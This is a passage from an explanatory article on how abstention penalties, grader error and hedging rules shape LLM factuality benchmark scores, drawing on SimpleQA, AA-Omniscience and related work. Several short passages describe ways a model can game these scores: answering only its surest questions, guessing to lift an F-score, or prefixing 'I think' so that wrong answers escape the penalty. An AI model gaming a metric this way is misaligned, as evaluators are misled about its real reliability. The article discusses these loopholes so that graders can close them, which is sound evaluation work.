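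### How coverage and accuracy make up the score

Suppose a model answers a share k of the questions and gets a share a of those answers right. Its mean score is k × [a − L(1 − a)]. Substituting t/(1 − t) for L gives

mean score = coverage × (accuracy on answered questions − t)/(1 − t).

The model scores above 0, the score for always abstaining, only if its accuracy on the questions it answers is above t. For a given accuracy, coverage determines how far the score is from 0.

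Artificial Analysis's November 2026 results for AA-Omniscience include an example of each kind at L = 9, where the threshold t is 90%. Leaving aside partial answers, Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 63% of the questions and got about 92.8% of those right, so it would score 0.63 × (0.928 − 0.9)/0.1, or about 0.18 points per question. Claude Fable 5.1 answered about 90% and got about 75.6% of those right, so it would score 0.90 × (0.756 − 0.9)/0.1, or about −1.30. At L = 3 the threshold is 75%, just below Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy, so its score is slightly above 0.

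In 2024, no model met the 90% standard on SimpleQA. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the test, gave L = 9 as an example of a penalty that would put every model tested below 0. Results on AA-Omniscience suggest that a model can now score above 0 at this penalty, though the comparison is rough because the questions are different.

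Models that behave very differently can get the same score. At t = 75%, a model that answers 80% of questions with 80% accuracy scores 0.16, and so does one that answers 20% of them with 95% accuracy. A reader who sees only the score can't tell which model would be more useful.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain* warns that the identity holds for each threshold separately. For example, its trained selector's average score on TriviaQA over thresholds of 65% and 85% was 0.042, but putting the selector's average coverage and accuracy into the formula with t = 75% gives 0.032. Both scores are on that paper's scale, which leaves out the division by 1 − t.

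When AA-Omniscience first appeared, a model that always abstained would have come fourth out of 36. Jackson and colleagues call this a limitation and consider halving the penalty, which would raise the score of a model that answers everything with 50% accuracy from 0 to 25. Halving L would be justified if a wrong answer does only half as much harm as a right answer does good. If not, the low scores were correct, and most of those models did worse on those questions than if they had given no answers.

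### Measures with a hidden threshold

Some evaluators avoid choosing a penalty by reporting accuracy on only the questions the model answers. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which reports this figure among others, notes that the measure rewards hedging. A model could reach 100% by answering only the question it is most sure about.

SimpleQA's main single metric was the F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on answered ones. With N questions, A answers and R right answers, it equals 2R/(N + A). One more answer, with probability p of being right, adds an average of 2p to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the F-score whenever p is greater than half the current F-score. This threshold is 20% for a model with an F-score of 40% and 40% for a model with an F-score of 80%, so weaker models can raise their scores with less certain guesses.

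This affected the rankings. GPT-4o had a higher F-score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 38.4 against 35.0. But it answered 60.8% of the questions wrongly, compared with Claude's 36.1%, and with a penalty of L = 1 per wrong answer it would have scored −22.6 to Claude's −7.2. Wei and colleagues recognised the flaw and said that a fixed penalty would avoid it, though the size of the penalty would be somewhat arbitrary.

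### One hidden penalty, one stated penalty or several

The AA-Omniscience prompt includes the fact that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer but not the size of the penalty, so the model can't calculate its break-even confidence.

An evaluation that leaves the penalty out of the prompt comes closer to measuring what users will get, because people rarely state a penalty when they ask a question. Evaluators can also rescore the same replies at any penalty L without running the model again.

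Stating the penalty makes the test fairer. Kalai and colleagues compare a hidden penalty to an exam that mentions an unspecified deduction, which students would reasonably complain about. They also expect developers to struggle to agree on the right penalty if it is hidden. Answers can be marked objectively against any threshold stated in the prompt, even an arbitrary or random one.

Testing a model at only one stated threshold can't show whether the model used it. The table compares two hypothetical models. Model A adjusts to the threshold, while Model B answers the same 55% of questions at every threshold and gets 86% of those right.

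| Stated threshold | A: coverage | A: accuracy on answers | A: score | B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 75% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 75% | 55% | 86% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 30% | 93% | 0.09 | −0.22 |

Model B happens to be about as cautious as a 75% threshold requires, and it loses almost nothing at 50%. The models' scores differ clearly only at the 90% threshold, although their coverage differs even at 50%. Kalai and colleagues call Model A's ability behavioural calibration, and propose testing for it by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds.

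Testing at several thresholds takes several times as much computation, and the results may depend on the wording of the rule, as they did in Moon's experiments. A reasonable compromise is to run the full set of questions once without a stated penalty, rescore those answers at several values of L, and run a smaller set of questions at two or three stated thresholds.

### Grading errors

A model earns points for what the grader accepts, which isn't always what is true. Suppose the grader rejects a share x of right answers and accepts a share y of wrong ones. An answer with probability p of being right then has probability p(1 − x) + (1 − p)y of earning the point. Setting this equal to t gives a new break-even confidence of

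(t − y)/(1 − x − y).

| | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect grader | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Rejects 10% of right answers | 56% | 83% | 100% |
| Accepts 10% of wrong answers | 44% | 72% | 89% |
| Both | 50% | 81% | 100% |

Rejecting right answers distorts scores far more when the penalty is heavy. At L = 9, if a grader rejects a tenth of right answers, even an answer that is certain to be right has only a 90% chance of earning the point, so answering never raises the expected score. A model that answers every question with 95% accuracy should average 0.50 points per question, but this grader would give it −0.45.

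Real graders make fewer mistakes than that, but enough to affect when a model should answer. To check SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions, and the automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. They traced 15 of these to the grader and 28 to faulty questions or reference answers. If about 4% of a model's right answers are marked wrong for these reasons, the break-even confidence at L = 9 rises from 90% to 94%. Above about L = 22, a model would score better on average by abstaining even when it is certain, so the nurse's penalty of 90 would be far too heavy for this test.

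Simple text matching can be much worse, because it marks right answers wrong when their wording is unexpected. Moon found that, on 240 replies, a language model agreed with 97.1% of human-checked labels and a text-matching program with 83.8%. The audit in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain* found 40 right answers that the program had marked wrong. The reviewer confirmed all 64 answers that the program had marked right, so every error in that sample lowered the models' scores.

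*The FACTS Leaderboard* averages three grades from a language model for each reply and allows a grade of "unknown" when the grader can't decide. Averaging reduces random grading errors, but it can't correct an error that a wrong reference answer causes in all three grades.

An evaluator who has measured the grader's error rates can adjust the penalty. If the grader rejects 10% of right answers, an answer that is 90% likely to be right earns the point 81% of the time. Deducting about 4.3 points (0.81/0.19) instead of 9 keeps the real threshold at 90%.

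### Why strict thresholds leave small differences

If a right answer scores 1, an abstention t and an error 0, a model that always abstains averages t per question. A model with perfect selection would answer exactly the questions it would get right, gaining 1 − t on each. Its average score would therefore be higher by (1 − t) × accuracy, where accuracy is the share of questions it would get right if it answered them all.

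Strict thresholds make reckless models easy to identify but leave little difference between the scores of good ones. Two models that answer only the questions they would get right, 60% of the total for one and 50% for the other, differ by 0.05 points per question at a 50% threshold but by only 0.01 at 90%. For Moon's 12 small checkpoints, the largest possible gain over always abstaining averaged 0.24 at a 50% threshold, 0.12 at 75% and 0.05 at 90%. At 90%, applying the threshold with a program scored 0.006 higher than the "I abstain" prompt, a difference that regrading about three of the 500 replies per checkpoint would have erased. Losses can be much larger at that threshold, where a model that gets every question wrong loses 0.9 points per question.

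The penalty scale enlarges the gaps between models, turning Moon's 0.006 into 0.063, but it enlarges random variation by the same factor. Suppose two models each answer 500 of 1,000 questions, and one gets 25 wrong and the other 35. At L = 9 they score 0.25 and 0.15. If their errors are independent, the difference would typically vary by about 0.075 by chance, so a lead of 0.10 is weak evidence that the first model is better. The evaluator would need more than 2,000 questions for that lead to be twice the typical chance variation.

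### Hedged replies

One example in AA-Omniscience's grading instructions asks who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. The correct answer is Carl Ginet. The model replies that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The instructions class this reply as not attempted, so it scores 0. SimpleQA's rules class any contradiction of the reference answer as incorrect, even a hedged one, so under them the model would probably lose L points for naming Goldman.

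Other evaluations also differ on what counts as a non-answer. The grader in *Cortex* (2026) counts expressions of uncertainty and vague answers as non-answers. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), raters judge any reply that commits to one or more candidate answers by its content, and record separately whether it is hedged ("I think"), qualified ("likely") or assertive ("definitely"). This keeps more information, but it needs careful definitions. When the two raters first coded uncertainty, their Cohen's kappa was 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. It rose to 1.0 after they reread the definitions.

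Any of these rules can work if the grader applies it equally to right and wrong answers. If the right answer "I think it was Ginet" earns a point but the wrong answer "I think it was Goldman" counts as a non-answer, a model can avoid the penalty by adding "I think", and L is effectively 0. To prevent this, the grader can decide whether a reply is an answer before seeing the reference answer.

Bad replies also escape the penalty if the grader counts them as abstentions, and at L = 9 each such mistake saves the model 9 points. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean version of SimpleQA, found that its automatic grader too readily labelled irrelevant answers and garbled text "not attempted", so the researchers added counter-examples to the grader's instructions.

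The choice of rule can greatly change the results. One reasoning model's abstention rate fell from 20% to 1% when Moon counted only open refusals.

### Long answers and code

In a long answer, the evaluator can give a point for each true claim and deduct L for each false one. Suppose a model could write a biography from 20 claims that are each 95% likely to be true and 10 that are each 60% likely. With L = 3, the first 20 claims gain 16 points in total on average and the other 10 lose 6, so the model should leave out the doubtful ones.

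If any error makes the whole biography count as wrong, the model should include far fewer claims. Assuming errors are independent, the 20 safe claims have only a 36% chance of all being true. The model would have to stop after five to stay above the 75% threshold.

Marking each claim separately seems better, but a model can then add obvious truths and earn a point for each. To prevent this, the evaluator can give credit only for claims on a prepared list of relevant facts, while still deducting for every false claim. With a single penalty L, a wrong publication date also loses as many points as a wrong drug dose, so dangerous errors may need a heavier deduction, as at Antwerp.

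For coding tasks, a patch could earn 1 point if it passes the tests and lose L points if it fails, with 0 for handing the task back. Suppose a good patch saves an engineer four hours and rejecting a bad one takes one hour. Then L is 1/4, and the model should submit any patch that is more than 20% likely to work. If bad patches usually reach customers and take 36 hours to fix, L is 9. Test suites can reject sound patches and accept broken ones, so the formula for grading errors also applies here.

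A coding agent can also raise its chance of success by running more tests before it decides whether to answer, which a model answering from memory can't do. The evaluator therefore has to fix the time or computation allowed, or a cautious agent may look better only because it used more. *Check The Scoreboard* suggests borrowing from the marking schemes that teachers use for programming and writing.

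### What to report

Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions respond to the threshold, which questions it answers, and how the grader codes abstentions. Together with the sources of error above, that suggests the following:

- **The rule shown to the model.** Give the exact prompt, including any line that names a way to abstain, and say whether it states the penalty.
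- **Coverage.** Give it separately for each threshold, with the rule for classing hedged replies.
- **Accuracy on answered questions.** Give this for each threshold too, with a margin of error. Readers can then calculate the score for any L that suits their own use. Accuracy when the model has to answer everything shows how much a perfect selector could have gained.
- **Response to changes in t.** Report how much coverage falls as t rises, and how often the model abstains on a question at a low threshold but answers it at a higher one. Repeating one threshold shows how many of these reversals are chance.
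- **Grader error.** Have people check a random sample of replies, and report separately how often the grader rejects right answers, accepts wrong ones and misclassifies abstentions. A single agreement figure isn't enough, because at L = 9 wrongly rejecting an answer costs the model 10 points, while mistaking a right answer for an abstention costs it only 1.
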